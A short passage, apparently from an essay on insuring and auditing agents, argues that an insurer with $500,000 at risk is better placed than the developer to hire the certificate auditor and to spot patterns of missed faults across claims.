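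A false certificate could also cost the merchants their insurance money. If the developer knew the certificate was false and used it to get cover, the insurer might cancel the policy and refuse to pay. The policy could instead require the insurer to compensate the merchants first and then recover the money from the developer.

The insurer has $500,000 at risk, which is 333 times as much as the auditor has, so it is a better candidate than the developer to hire the auditor. It could also require the auditor to deposit a stake with it. The insurer would see claims from every insured agent the auditor had approved, so it could notice a pattern of missed faults that a challenger looking at a single certificate would not.
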